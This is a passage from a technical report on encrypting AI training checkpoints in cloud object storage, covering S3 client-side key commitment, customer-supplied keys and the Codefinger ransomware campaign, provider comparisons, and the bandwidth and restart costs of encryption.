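A malicious insider or a compromised training process could do more, because it controls the ciphertext from the start. It could save a shard that decrypts to the real weights under one key and to altered weights under another, then swap the instruction file after the team has tested the model. The object would not change, so comparing its hash with an earlier one would not detect the swap. Storing two complete sets of weights would roughly double the size of the shard, which the team might notice, but a short malicious program in a pickle file would add almost nothing.

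The swap does not help anyone read a checkpoint, because the attacker already knows the second key and learns nothing about the original one. The advisory therefore rates the effect on confidentiality as none, the effect on integrity as high, and the overall severity as medium.

### Key commitment and how to migrate

Key commitment closes this gap by storing a fingerprint of the data key in the object's metadata. The new versions of the library derive the fingerprint from the data key with HKDF, the key derivation function that Lustre's encryption also uses. On download, the library recomputes the fingerprint from the unwrapped key and stops if the two fingerprints differ. An attacker would need to find a second data key with the same fingerprint, which is infeasible. They also can't change the stored fingerprint without writing a new object. AWS says this adds 56 bytes per object, which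 comes to 57 kB for a checkpoint of 1,024 objects.

Even with key commitment, someone who can both write to the bucket and wrap data keys can upload a new checkpoint with a valid fingerprint. Detecting this requires a digital signature over the ciphertext and either the wrapped key or the fingerprint.

AWS released the fix in two steps, so that programs still running the old version would not suddenly come across objects they can't read. A team with existing checkpoints can migrate as follows:

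1. Update every program that reads checkpoints to the last minor release of the old version. For Java this is 3.6.0, which can read objects with key commitment but does not write them by default.
2. Move to the new major version (4.x for Java, Go and .NET, and 3.x for C++, PHP and Ruby) with the policy `RequireEncryptAllowDecrypt`. New checkpoints then have key commitment, and old ones still load.
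3. When the team no longer needs the old checkpoints, or has encrypted them again, switch to `RequireEncryptRequireDecrypt`. The library will then refuse objects without key commitment.

Java programs also have to replace the call `builder()` with `builderV4()`, as AWS's *S3 Encryption Client Migration (V2 to V3)* explains. Old checkpoints whose keys are in instruction files remain open to the attack until step 3. AWS lists no workaround. Most training runs delete intermediate checkpoints within days or weeks, so a team may need to re-encrypt only the few it keeps. The Python version was not on the list of affected libraries, and it uses key commitment and the strict policy by default.

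### Using the library with PyTorch

Many training jobs on AWS save to S3 through the Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch, which writes checkpoints directly from memory. AWS's *Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch now supports Distributed Checkpoint* (2024) announced support for PyTorch's distributed checkpoints, which many processes save and load in parallel. The connector can't use the Encryption Client as it stands because, according to AWS's *s3torchconnector.dcp*, its file system class accepts only the connector's own type of S3 client, while the Encryption Client wraps the one from boto3, AWS's general Python library. AWS's *Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch* does not mention client-side encryption.

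The simplest solution is to leave out the connector:

1. Each process uses PyTorch's ordinary writer to save its shard as several files in a directory held in host memory.
2. A background program uploads these files with the Encryption Client's `upload_file` and then deletes them.
3. At a restart, the program downloads and verifies the files before PyTorch loads them.

The library then handles all the cryptography, and PyTorch never receives unverified data. This approach requires up to 109 GB of extra memory on a writing node during a save, and a process that needs a single tensor has to download the whole file containing it.

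A team that wants to keep the connector can encrypt the data before the connector receives it. PyTorch lets programs transform the byte stream when saving a checkpoint and reverse the transformation when loading it. The published example compresses the data, but comments in PyTorch's source code, in a copy hosted by Gemfury, also list encryption as a use. The connector's writer extends PyTorch's file writer and accepts additional arguments, so it can probably pass on such a transformation. PyTorch marks the argument for transformations, `_extensions`, as internal, so it may change between releases.

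With this approach, the team has to write or choose the encryption format and request the data keys itself. The connector's default reader fetches byte ranges, so the format must let it verify each range separately, for example with a tag for every tensor or chunk. PyTorch stores the checkpoint's index in a separate pickle file, which the transformation does not appear to cover. Unless the team also authenticates the index, an intruder could add code to it that runs at the next restart.

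The AWS Encryption SDK, a general library that encrypts data for storage anywhere, could supply the format for encrypted checkpoints. AWS's *Understanding Amazon S3 client-side encryption options* warns that the SDK and the S3 Encryption Client can't read each other's output. The SDK's Python version also had its own key commitment problem, which AWS disclosed that April in *CVE-2026-6550* (2026). An attacker with local access could bypass the commitment policy through a shared key cache, so a team that caches data keys should use at least version 3.3.1 or 4.0.5.

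## Customer-supplied keys that the storage service uses

Amazon S3 can also encrypt the checkpoint itself, with a key that the training job sends with each request. AWS calls this SSE-C, for server-side encryption with customer-provided keys. The job can upload a shard over many connections at once, and an intruder who steals only a read permission can't read the checkpoint. Although the customer owns the key, S3 handles both the key and the plaintext on every upload and download. Ransomware attackers have also used SSE-C against S3 customers, and since April 2026 new buckets have rejected SSE-C uploads unless the owner allows them.

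### From upload to download

A program asks for SSE-C by adding three headers, which are labelled fields in a web request. AWS's *Specifying server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* lists them as the algorithm name (always AES256), the 256-bit key written as text, and an MD5 hash of the key, which lets S3 notice if the key got damaged on the way. For one shard the exchange goes like this:

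1. The training process generates a random key and saves a copy outside the bucket.
2. It uploads the shard over HTTPS with the three headers.
3. S3 encrypts the data with that key as it writes to disk.
4. S3 stores a value for checking the key later and removes the key itself from memory.
5. At a restart, the process sends a download request with the same three headers.
6. S3 checks the key against the stored value, decrypts the shard and returns plaintext.

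The stored value is an HMAC (a keyed hash) of the customer's key, computed with a random salt. According to AWS, nobody can recover the key from it or use it to decrypt the object. Because of the salt, the values also don't reveal which objects share a key.

A program must send the key even to request an object's size. To copy an object, it sends the old key and, if the copy should also use SSE-C, a new one. S3 then re-encrypts the data itself, so a team can change keys without downloading 14 TB.

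S3 rejects requests that send a customer-provided key over unencrypted HTTP, but by then the key has already crossed the network in readable form. AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* advises customers to treat such a key as compromised.

### Why uploads stay parallel

With server-side encryption, the data travels unencrypted inside an encrypted HTTPS connection, according to Apache Hadoop. The training node therefore does only the TLS encryption that any HTTPS upload needs. With client-side encryption, the node encrypts every byte twice, once for storage and once for the connection.

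S3 also handles nonces and block order, so a program can send the parts of a large object in parallel. AWS's *UploadPart* requires each part to carry the same key headers as the request that started the upload. In the running example, a process could send its 13.7 GB shard as 204 parts of up to 64 MiB over 11 connections, which takes 14 seconds at 90 MB/s per connection. SSE-C needs no key requests, whereas matching this speed with the S3 Encryption Client's low-level upload meant splitting each shard into 11 objects, which came to 11,264 key requests per save.

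Each process sends its raw key once to start the upload and again with each part, so a save involves 209,920 requests that contain a key. Any proxy or debugging log that records full request headers will also record the keys.

SSE-C doesn't work with the faster S3 Express One Zone storage class.

### Looking after the keys

S3 keeps no wrapped copy of the key, so the customer has to record which key belongs to which object. If the customer loses a key, the checkpoint encrypted with it cannot be recovered.

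Hadoop's S3 client can hold only one SSE-C key at a time, and directory listings can fail if a bucket contains objects encrypted under different keys. Hadoop therefore advises using one key per bucket, and the team should never change that key. A single key is easy to manage, but if it leaks, it works for every checkpoint in the bucket.

A custom checkpoint writer can avoid this by deriving each object's key from a single run key, like the derived shard keys described earlier. The team then has to back up only the run key. S3 receives the object keys but never the run key, so someone who captures one object key can decrypt only that shard. A key service could wrap the run key, and each node would unwrap it once when the job starts, so saves would still need no calls to the service.

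A thief needs both the object key and permission to read the object. S3 also answers a download request with either plaintext or an error, never with ciphertext. This gives SSE-C one advantage over client-side encryption, where a thief can copy the ciphertext today and decrypt it whenever a key leaks. If an SSE-C key leaks, the team can copy the objects to a new key and delete the old versions, after which the leaked key is useless. (An intruder who can change the bucket's replication settings might get around this by having S3 send encrypted replicas to a bucket of their own.)

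SSE-C makes checkpoints awkward to share. To let an evaluation team load one, the training team has to give it the raw key. The training team can later withdraw the S3 permission, but it can't take back the key. AWS's managed services can't decrypt SSE-C objects on their own, so a service that expects to read a model from S3 will fail. With SSE-KMS, an administrator grants and withdraws permission to use a key that nobody sees.

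Auditing is also weaker with SSE-C. If the customer turns on object-level logging, CloudTrail can record reads and writes of S3 objects and show which requests used SSE-C. But there is no second log from a key service, and no encryption context to link a decryption to a training run and step.

S3 has been able to replicate SSE-C objects to a second bucket since October 2022 (AWS, 2022). Reading the replica requires the original key, so a team that loses its keys can't recover its data from a backup in another region.

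### The ransomware campaign reported in January 2025

On January 13, 2025, the security company Halcyon reported that attackers were using SSE-C to lock companies out of their own data. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) names the attacker "Codefinger" and describes two victims. Both attacks had happened by December 18, 2024, when Halcyon's *AWS S3 Encryption Ransomware Threat Bulletin* (2024) warned the company's own customers. The attack didn't exploit a flaw in S3. It went as follows:

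1. The attacker found AWS access keys, which are login credentials and not encryption keys, that someone had exposed or leaked. They had to allow both reading and writing of S3 objects.
2. The attacker generated an AES-256 key and had S3 encrypt the victim's objects with it.
3. They set a lifecycle rule, S3's mechanism for automatic clean-up, to delete the files within seven days.
4. They left a ransom note in each affected directory, with a Bitcoin address and a warning that any change to permissions or files would end the negotiations.

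S3 discarded the attacker's key after each request, as it does with any customer-supplied key. The logs contained only an HMAC of the key, so AWS could not restore the data.

AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes the same pattern across AWS's own systems, where large numbers of copy requests overwrote objects with versions encrypted under a new key. The copying happens inside S3, so an attacker could lock the owner out of a 14 TB checkpoint without downloading it.

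Halcyon wrote that there was no known way to recover the data without paying, but this is true only for victims with no other copy. S3 Versioning keeps the old version of an overwritten object. AWS recommends turning it on and keeping a second copy of critical data, perhaps in a separate account. Versioning won't help if the stolen credentials also allow the attacker to delete old versions.

AWS said its automatic countermeasures had already stopped a high percentage of attempts, but that it could not reliably distinguish a thief with valid credentials from the customer. It identified long-term access keys as the root cause and advised customers to use short-lived credentials, watch for unusual access, and block SSE-C wherever no application needs it.

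Any bucket that accepted SSE-C requests was exposed, even if the victim didn't use SSE-C. Encrypting checkpoints on the training nodes would not have helped, because S3 will also encrypt data that is already encrypted. Intruders with write permission can always destroy checkpoints, but SSE-C gave them an easy way to hold the data for ransom.

### Off by default since April 2026

AWS introduced a bucket setting that blocks SSE-C on November 19, 2025, and gave notice that it would become the default. The rollout began on April 6, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), and finished that month in 37 regions. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* sets out the effects:

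- New buckets block SSE-C, in every account. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are the only exceptions.
- Existing buckets block it too if the account contained no SSE-C objects.
- If any bucket in an account contained SSE-C objects, AWS left all the account's existing buckets alone.

The FAQ attributes the change to SSE-C's lack of flexibility and doesn't mention ransomware, though the new default matches what AWS had advised after the attacks.

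A bucket that blocks SSE-C returns an HTTP 403 "AccessDenied" error for any upload, copy or replication that requests SSE-C. Programs can still read older SSE-C objects with the right key, according to AWS's *Blocking or unblocking SSE-C for a general purpose bucket*. A training job that resumes after someone blocks SSE-C on its bucket would therefore load its last checkpoint normally and fail only at its next save. If a background writer does the saving and only logs its errors, training could continue for days without saving a usable checkpoint. The job should write a small SSE-C test object before training starts and stop if the write fails.

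Teams that create a new bucket for each run are the most likely to run into the block. To keep using SSE-C, their setup script has to allow it after creating the bucket. In Python:

```
s3.put_bucket_encryption(
    Bucket="run-17-checkpoints",
    ServerSideEncryptionConfiguration={"Rules": [{
        "ApplyServerSideEncryptionByDefault": {"SSEAlgorithm": "AES256"},
        "BlockedEncryptionTypes": {"EncryptionType": ["NONE"]}}]})
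```

The call replaces the bucket's default encryption settings, so if the bucket uses an AWS KMS key by default, the call must specify that key instead of "AES256". A new bucket that receives replicas of SSE-C checkpoints needs the same change, or replication fails.

The script also needs the permission `s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration`. The training job should not have it, because an intruder with the job's credentials could unblock SSE-C and encrypt the checkpoints with their own key, as Codefinger did.

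The other option is to stop using SSE-C. AWS News Feed's *Advanced notice* (2025), a third-party summary of the announcement, reports that AWS recommends SSE-KMS for most customers and client-side encryption for requirements that SSE-KMS can't meet. A team that chose SSE-C to avoid calls to the key service now has less reason to use it, since 1,024 calls per save are a tenth of AWS KMS's lowest default quota. The team can convert old checkpoints with a copy request that supplies the old key and specifies SSE-KMS.

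### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage offer nearly the same feature, and both still accept customer-supplied keys by default. The client sends a 256-bit AES key with each request, and the service discards the key afterwards.

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the feature | SSE-C | Customer-supplied encryption keys | Customer-provided keys |
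| New buckets or containers | Blocked until the owner allows it | Allowed unless the owner restricts it | Allowed |
| What the service keeps | Salted HMAC of the key | SHA-256 hash of the key | SHA-256 hash of the key |
| Changing an object's key | Copy inside S3 | Rewrite inside Cloud Storage | Download and upload again |
| Copying to another location | Replication works, with the same key | Storage Transfer Service can't copy the objects | Object replication doesn't work |

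Google Cloud stores the key's hash in the object's metadata, which customers can use to identify the right key. Its command-line tool finds the match automatically among up to 100 decryption keys, too few for a checkpoint with 1,024 shard keys. The hash is unsalted, which is harmless for a random key, but if a team derived its key from a weak passphrase, anyone who could read the hash could test guesses against it.

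According to Google Cloud's *Customer-supplied encryption keys*, last updated in February 2025, Google generates the keys that encrypt an object's chunks and uses the customer's key to wrap those keys. The storage system holds the raw customer key and the chunk keys in memory during each request, so Google handles the same secrets that AWS does. In principle, Google could change the customer's key by rewrapping a few short keys, but its documentation describes rewriting the whole object.

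Uploads to Google can also run in parallel. If a process uploads a shard as several objects and then has Google join them, all the objects must use the same key.

Since April 2, 2026, owners of Google Cloud Storage buckets have been able to choose which kinds of encryption a bucket accepts for new objects, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage release notes*. Google Cloud's *Enforce or restrict the encryption types for a bucket* suggests restricting customer-supplied keys to protect against ransomware. Google allows these keys by default, so a team that doesn't use them has to set the restriction itself.

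On Azure, a request without the right key fails with a 409 error. Microsoft suggests keeping the keys in Azure Key Vault. Changing keys is slow for large checkpoints because the data has to be downloaded from Azure's storage and uploaded again.

Smaller providers have copied Amazon's interface. CoreWeave offers SSE-C on its object storage, and VAST Data's *Server-Side Encryption with Customer-Provided Keys (SSE-C)* describes the same headers for storage clusters that customers can run themselves. When they do, their own storage administrators run the servers that handle the keys, rather than a cloud company's staff. The European cloud provider Exoscale also followed AWS in blocking SSE-C by default on new buckets. It announced on May 29 that the change would take effect 30 days later, and gave as one reason that replication and other features of its storage don't work with SSE-C objects (Exoscale,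 2026).

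## The cost in checkpoint write bandwidth

Encryption need not slow a save if the node encrypts one chunk while it sends another. Recent server processors encrypt about 10 GB/s or more on a single core, which is faster than the 7.8 GB/s each writing node in the running example has to send. Making an extra copy of the data in memory can take longer than encrypting it. With asynchronous saving, neither step delays the training loop unless saves are so close together that one has to wait for the previous one to finish.

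### Adding the times or taking the longer one

Call the size of the checkpoint V, the speed at which storage accepts it W, and the speed at which all the writing nodes together encrypt it E. If every process encrypts its whole shard before it starts writing, the save takes

T = V/E + V/W

If each process sends a chunk as soon as it has encrypted it, and encrypts the next one in the meantime, the slower of the two jobs sets the time:

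T ≈ max(V/E, V/W)

This leaves out the wait for the first chunk, which is 13 milliseconds for 64 MiB at 5 GB/s.

An overlapped save runs at full speed as long as E is at least W, so it needs

cores = W / (encryption speed of one core)

At a cautious estimate of 5 GB/s per core, encrypting data as fast as 1 TB/s storage can accept it takes 200 cores, or about 1.6 on each of the 128 writing nodes.

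| Cores that encrypt | Time to encrypt 14 TB | Whole save, encrypting first | Whole save, overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each writing node | 21.9 s | 35.9 s | 21.9 s |
| Two on each writing node | 10.9 s | 24.9 s | 14 s |
| Eight on each writing node | 2.7 s | 16.7 s | 14 s |
| One on each of all 2,048 nodes | 1.4 s | 15.4 s | 14 s |

If a checkpoint is fully encrypted before writing begins, the storage sits idle during encryption. The share of write bandwidth lost is W/(E + W), where E is the encryption speed and W is the storage's write bandwidth. This comes to 61% with one core per node and 16% with eight. Adding cores reduces the loss but never removes it. If encryption and writing overlap, two cores per node are enough to avoid it.

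The last row assumes that all 16 copies of the model share the save, each writing a sixteenth of the checkpoint. Each node then sends 0.49 GB/s and needs a tenth of a core. Maurya and colleagues measured a similar division on a 13-billion-parameter model, where dividing the optimizer state among 16 copies cut the data each GPU had to save from 10.4 GB to 650 MB. The fixed work in every save, such as building headers and creating files, then took up a larger share of the time. The running example would also have 16,384 shards, and requesting a data key for each in the same second would exceed the smallest AWS KMS quota.

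Most storage is slower than 1 TB/s. At the 50 to 200 GB/s that Lockwood saw in production, a writing node needs only 0.08 to 0.3 of a core for encryption. Amazon's encryption library uploads the parts of an object one at a time, so the cipher is idle most of the time. Uploading over HTTPS encrypts the data a second time, which roughly doubles the work.

### How fast one core encrypts

Server processors have long had instructions that carry out a round of AES on one 16-byte block. A newer set called VAES does this for two or four blocks at once, and a related instruction speeds up the multiplications that compute GCM's tag in the same way. Intel has offered VAES since its Ice Lake generation (2019) and AMD since Zen 3 (2020), but software took several years to adopt it.

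Eric Biggers of Google wrote much of the new AES code for Linux. His *Faster AES-XTS on modern x86_64 CPUs* (2024) reported speed gains of 151% on Intel's Sapphire Rapids and 155% on AMD's Zen 4. That code went into Linux 6.10, according to Phoronix's *Linux 6.10 Makes AES-XTS Disk/File Encryption Much Faster*. A similar rewrite of AES-GCM followed for Linux 6.11, and his *x86_64 AES-GCM improvements* (2024) reported that it was up to 162% faster.

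Programs that encrypt their own files use a library outside the kernel. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* added Biggers's GCM code to that library, Google's version of OpenSSL, and includes measurements on four processors. BoringSSL's *Add VAES + AVX2 optimized AES-GCM* covers AMD's older Zen 3 servers. Biggers (2025), in *fscrypt*, gives an XTS speed for Emerald Rapids, the Intel generation after Sapphire Rapids. All speeds in the table are for one core and 256-bit AES.

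| Processor | GCM, older code | GCM, newer code | XTS, older code | XTS, newer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 3 server | 4.0 GB/s | about 7.2 GB/s | Not given | Not given |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 4.8 GB/s | 12.7 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s | 12.2 GB/s |
| Intel Emerald Rapids | 5.2 GB/s | 14.0 GB/s | Not given | 16.2 GB/s |
| AMD Zen 4 | 4.2 GB/s | 10.1 GB/s | 4.2 GB/s | 10.9 GB/s |
| AMD Zen 5 desktop | 7.2 GB/s | 26.4 GB/s | Not given | Not given |

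The assumed 5 GB/s is therefore roughly the older code's speed. With the newer code on Zen 4 or either Intel server processor, a writing node in the running example needs 0.6 to 0.8 of a core for GCM.

Zen 5 servers are faster still. Biggers (2025) measured 35.2 GB/s on a single thread, apparently with 128-bit AES-XTS. AES runs 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so the 256-bit speed would be about 25 GB/s.

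The GCM speeds are for 16 KB messages and the XTS speeds for 4 KB. Every message has some fixed overhead, so GCM on Sapphire Rapids drops to 10.6 GB/s for 4 KB messages and 0.8 GB/s for 64-byte messages. Encrypting in chunks of a few megabytes avoids this loss.

Benchmarks like these encrypt small messages repeatedly, so the data probably stays in the processor's cache, whereas a checkpoint comes from main memory. Biggers (2025) multiplied the speed of one core by the number of cores to estimate that a whole Emerald Rapids processor could encrypt 110 to 1,100 GB/s, depending on the model. But the processor's eight memory channels carry at most 358 GB/s, and the cipher has to read and write every byte, which limits encryption from main memory to about 180 GB/s. That limit is still 23 times the rate a writing node needs.

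A node with recent hardware may still run the older AES-XTS code because Lustre's client uses the kernel's implementation, and many clusters run long-term Linux distributions with older kernels. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, for example, uses kernel 5.14, which lacks the 2024 speed-up unless Red Hat has added it.

The VAES figures also don't apply to nodes with ARM processors, such as NVIDIA's Grace. Biggers measured 4.3 GB/s for AES-256-XTS on a Qualcomm phone chip with ARM's AES instructions. A server core should reach a similar speed, so 5 GB/s is a reasonable starting point for ARM nodes too.

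### Extra copies

Zhu and colleagues timed saves in their encrypted file format, CryptoTensors. They tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on a server with 512 GB of memory and a 10 TB hard disk. They ran each test 20 times, comparing ordinary Safetensors files with files encrypted under AES-256-GCM.

The paper reports that encrypted saves in PyTorch took 62% longer on average, but that figure matches only the four smaller models, whose saves took 56 to 71% longer. In the paper's results, saves took 93% longer for the 14-billion-parameter model and 95.5% longer for the largest, which took 150 seconds with encryption and 77 without. The average increase across all six models is 73%.

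These percentages are a poor guide to saves to shared storage. The largest model is about 65 GB, so its unencrypted save ran at 0.85 GB/s, several times the write speed of a single hard disk. Linux was probably still holding most of the data in its page cache when timing ended, so the test mainly compares work done in memory.

Zhu and colleagues also broke down the time for one tensor of 151,936 × 1,024 numbers. At two bytes each, it takes up 311 MB, or about 300 MiB. Saving it took 0.399 seconds without encryption and 0.611 with it. Of the 0.21 seconds added, encryption accounted for 0.046 and copying memory for 0.165. The speeds follow directly:

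encryption: 311 MB / 0.0458 s = 6.8 GB/s

copying: 311 MB / 0.1654 s = 1.9 GB/s

Copying the data takes longer than encrypting it, even though encryption also reads and writes every byte, probably because the library requests fresh memory for each copy. Linux has to find, clear and map every page of that memory when the program first touches it, and this work is done by the time encryption starts. Allocating new bounce pages slows Lustre's client in a similar way.

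At these speeds, one thread would take 7.3 seconds to copy a 13.7 GB shard and 2.0 seconds to encrypt it. A faster cipher could save at most those two seconds. The copy also raised peak memory use by about 50%.

CryptoTensors makes the copy because it encrypts data in place, and the calling program still needs the original weights. A checkpoint writer can avoid the copy by reading plaintext from one buffer and writing ciphertext to another in a single pass, reusing the second buffer for every chunk. With asynchronous saving, it can instead encrypt the snapshot in host memory in place, since nothing else needs that snapshot. Maurya and colleagues reserve memory for their snapshots once and reuse it for every save, which also avoids the overhead of allocating new pages.

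Zhu and colleagues also tried encrypting only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random tenth of them made saving an 8-billion-parameter model take about 5% longer. This is a poor tradeoff for a secret model, because a thief can still read all the other tensors.

Write speed can vary widely with the software around the cipher, even when the cipher is the same. AMD's *Accelerating Applications with AOCL Cryptography* (2026) describes tests with RocksDB, a database engine that can encrypt everything it writes. With AMD's own library and AES-256 in counter mode (GCM without the tag), sequential writes stayed within 2% of the unencrypted speed on current AMD and Intel servers. A configuration built on OpenSSL with the same cipher reached only about 60% of the unencrypted speed.

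AMD doesn't break down that gap, and it has an interest in making its own library look good. Part of the gap must come from something other than raw AES speed. In another AMD test, which used AES-256-GCM on 16 KB pieces of data in the ClickHouse database, AMD's library was no faster than OpenSSL on the Intel server and 26% faster on the AMD server. A team should therefore time a complete save with its own software before it buys processors or changes ciphers.

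### What asynchronous saving hides

With asynchronous saving, a background thread can encrypt the snapshot without pausing training any longer. Maurya and colleagues timed each step of saving a 7-billion-parameter model on Polaris, a supercomputer with Lustre storage and four GPUs per node. They compared three programs: the default saving code in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library; TorchSnapshot, an asynchronous library for PyTorch; and their own DataStates-LLM. The times are for one GPU's share of the checkpoint, about 12 GB.

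| Step | DeepSpeed | TorchSnapshot | DataStates-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare metadata and serialize | 3.9 s | 0.03 s | 0.02 s |
| Copy from GPU to host memory | 1.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Write from host memory to Lustre | 16.1 s | 11.5 s | 3.8 s |

None of them encrypted anything, but it is easy to estimate how long encryption would take, because Polaris has the same generation of AMD processor (Zen 3) that was used in BoringSSL's tests. One core would encrypt 12 GB in 3.0 seconds with the older GCM code and in 1.7 seconds with the newer code.

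DeepSpeed's default code pauses training for about 22 seconds while it does all three steps. Encrypting first would lengthen the pause by 8 to 14%. DataStates-LLM does the last two steps in the background. If it encrypted each chunk while writing the previous one, even the older encryption code would keep up with the 3.8-second write, and training would wait no longer than it does without encryption. Four processes encrypting at once would occupy about 3 of the node's 32 cores with the older code, and fewer than 2 with the newer code.

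DeepSpeed could also offset the time encryption adds by cutting serialization. Its serialization step takes 3.9 seconds, longer than encryption would, and most of that work is unnecessary because tensors are already plain runs of bytes. The two asynchronous programs skip serialization for tensors.

Encryption slows checkpoint writes less noticeably when the saving software is itself slow. According to Maurya and colleagues, PyTorch's standard save function writes about 1 GB/s on a node capable of 10 GB/s, so a single core running the older code encrypts four times as fast as the function writes. A program that wrote at the full 10 GB/s would need two and a half such cores for encryption. Teams that speed up their saves should therefore measure the effect of encryption again.

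Even a badly placed encryption step lengthens a whole run only modestly. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which checkpointing took up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases. If encryption made each save 14% longer, a run that spent 12% of its time on saves would take 1.7% longer, and one that spent 43% would take 6% longer.

### When background work slows training

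Saving checkpoints can slow training several-fold when saves come so close together that each has to wait for the one before. In *Checkmate*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT3-XL, a fairly small language model, on four nodes and saved it after every step. A step took 1.77 seconds without saving. Synchronous saving made it 9.5 times as long, asynchronous saving 8.45 times, and PyTorch's distributed saving, which divides the checkpoint among the nodes, 3.5 times.

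A step with synchronous saving took about 16.8 seconds, compared with 15.0 for asynchronous saving. The 1.8-second difference is roughly the length of one training step, which was the only work the background write could overlap with. In a job like this, encrypting the checkpoint before the write would add the full encryption time to the stall, while encrypting during the write would add almost nothing, as long as the encryption kept pace with the write.

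The running example has much more slack. Its overlapped save takes 14 seconds at 1 TB/s and 280 seconds at 50 GB/s, and encryption changes neither figure if each writing node has two spare cores. A job that saves every half hour would even have time to encrypt on one core before writing.

Host memory can limit checkpoint saves before encryption time does. Maurya and colleagues reserved 80 GB of host memory per node for snapshots, about enough for one complete save of the node's four GPUs. When this space is full, the next save waits. Putting the ciphertext in a second full-sized buffer would double the space needed, adding 109 GB per writing node in the running example. Encrypting in place needs no extra space. Encrypting in chunks through small separate buffers needs 2.1 GB, with four 64 MiB chunks for each of the eight processes.

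Encryption may also compete for processor cores with data loading, which reads, decodes and batches the training data. Encrypting each save takes a writing node 21.9 core-seconds, which averages about 1% of one core if the node saves every half hour. But the work arrives in a burst, so a node with no idle cores could fall behind on data loading during the save. Because accelerators exchange gradients at every step, one late node delays all the others. Reserving two cores for encryption prevents this.

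Some processors also lower their clock speed when a program uses the widest vector instructions, which can slow other work on the same chip. For this reason, Biggers's XTS code uses 256-bit registers instead of 512-bit ones on Ice Lake and some other Intel processors.

Writing less data reduces all these costs. Sun and colleagues observed that a model's layers change at different rates during fine-tuning and other post-training. Their program, LayerCheck, adds up the changes to each layer and saves the layer, with its optimizer state, when the total passes a threshold. In their tests, most layers reached the threshold about every 200 steps. Saving layers this way cut the total size of the checkpoints by up to a factor of 22.6 and spread the writes over time, so encryption would need fewer cores at any one moment.

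A checkpoint assembled this way contains layers from different steps. After a restart from such a checkpoint, the training loss differed by at most 0.54% from that of an uninterrupted run. Like an incremental save, the checkpoint needs an authenticated list of which step each part comes from. If each layer has its own file, the storage service can also see which layers are changing fastest.

Checkmate moves checkpointing off the training nodes. Network switches send a copy of the gradients to separate servers without GPUs, which apply the same updates and so always have a current copy of the model. In tests, this allowed a checkpoint at every step with almost no slowdown. Those servers could also encrypt the state and write it to storage, but they need the same protection as the training nodes because they receive the gradients and hold the whole model as plaintext.

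### Straight from the accelerator to storage

With GPUDirect Storage, the node's processor never handles the data, so something else has to encrypt it before it leaves the node.

The simplest solution is to save through host memory. On Polaris, the link between each GPU and host memory carries up to 25 GB/s. At that speed, a 13.7 GB shard reaches host memory in 0.55 seconds, compared with the 14 seconds it takes to write to storage. Writing directly from GPU to storage makes more sense when the storage can accept data from each GPU at close to the link's speed.

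A GPU could also encrypt the data before sending it out. In the running example, each GPU would have to encrypt just under 1 GB/s. Training still needs the original weights, so the ciphertext must go in a separate buffer in GPU memory, though the buffer only has to hold a few chunks. GPU programs have no equivalent of the processor's AES instructions and must compute the cipher with ordinary ones, which takes time from training unless the GPU is idle for part of the save.

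Some network cards, including NVIDIA's ConnectX-6, can apply AES-XTS to storage blocks as they pass through. XTS suits this because it adds no bytes and the card can handle each block separately. The file system has to specify which key and block number the card should use. fscrypt can pass such instructions to inline hardware, which encrypts data on its way to a drive, but only on the ext4 and F2FS file systems. Lustre would need new code to do the same for network cards, and the encrypted data would lack authentication tags, like the rest of Lustre's encryption.

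A hardware accelerator can encrypt data more slowly than a CPU core. Biggers compared Emerald Rapids cores with Intel's QuickAssist, an accelerator that takes data from memory, encrypts it and puts it back. With 256-bit AES-XTS and 4 KB messages, a core encrypted 16.2 GB/s and QuickAssist 0.289 GB/s. The core took a quarter of a microsecond per message and QuickAssist about 14 microseconds, nearly all of which went into handing over the work and waiting for the result.

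The test sent one message at a time, as fscrypt does. QuickAssist would do better with larger messages, or many at once, but it would have to become more than 55 times faster to beat one core. The result is weak evidence about GPUs and network cards, because a GPU would encrypt large chunks already in its own memory, and a network card would encrypt data that has to pass through it anyway. Biggers found that inline hardware, which works much like such a card, performs well. Before choosing either, a team should time a full save on its own nodes, because the encryption unit's speed does not include the time taken to pass work to it.

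QuickAssist can also slow a checkpoint even if nobody chose to use it. In an earlier message in the same discussion, Biggers (2025) reported that Linux loaded the QuickAssist driver automatically and ranked it above the much faster processor code, so fscrypt would use it. At 0.289 GB/s, one thread would take more than six minutes to encrypt a writing node's 109 GB. Biggers wrote a patch that makes fscrypt ignore such drivers, but it may not reach Lustre, which has its own copy of fscrypt. Administrators can check `/proc/crypto`, which lists the available AES-XTS drivers and their priorities, and disable the QuickAssist driver if it ranks first.

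## The cost in restart time

A save can run in the background while training continues, but during a restart every accelerator waits until the slowest process has loaded its part of the checkpoint. Decryption itself usually adds a few seconds at most, because reading the data takes longer. Extra copies in memory, or thousands of processes calling the key service at once, can add more. The longest delay occurs when nobody can use the wrapping key, because the checkpoint can't be decrypted without it.

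### The steps of a restart

Several slow steps come before a job reads any checkpoint data. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that NCCL, the NVIDIA library through which GPUs exchange data, waits ten minutes by default before it reports a failure. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) timed restarts at Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Finding replacement machines took up to five minutes, or much less with machines on standby. The first training step took up to several minutes, while later steps took about 20 seconds. The table combines these figures with estimates for the running example.

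| Step | Time | Does encryption add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | Up to 10 minutes | No |
| Replace failed nodes and start the programs | Up to 5 minutes or more | No |
| Connect the GPUs to each other | 17 s with 16,000 GPUs, about 200 s with 98,000 | No |
| Fetch the wrapped data keys | One small read per shard | Yes |
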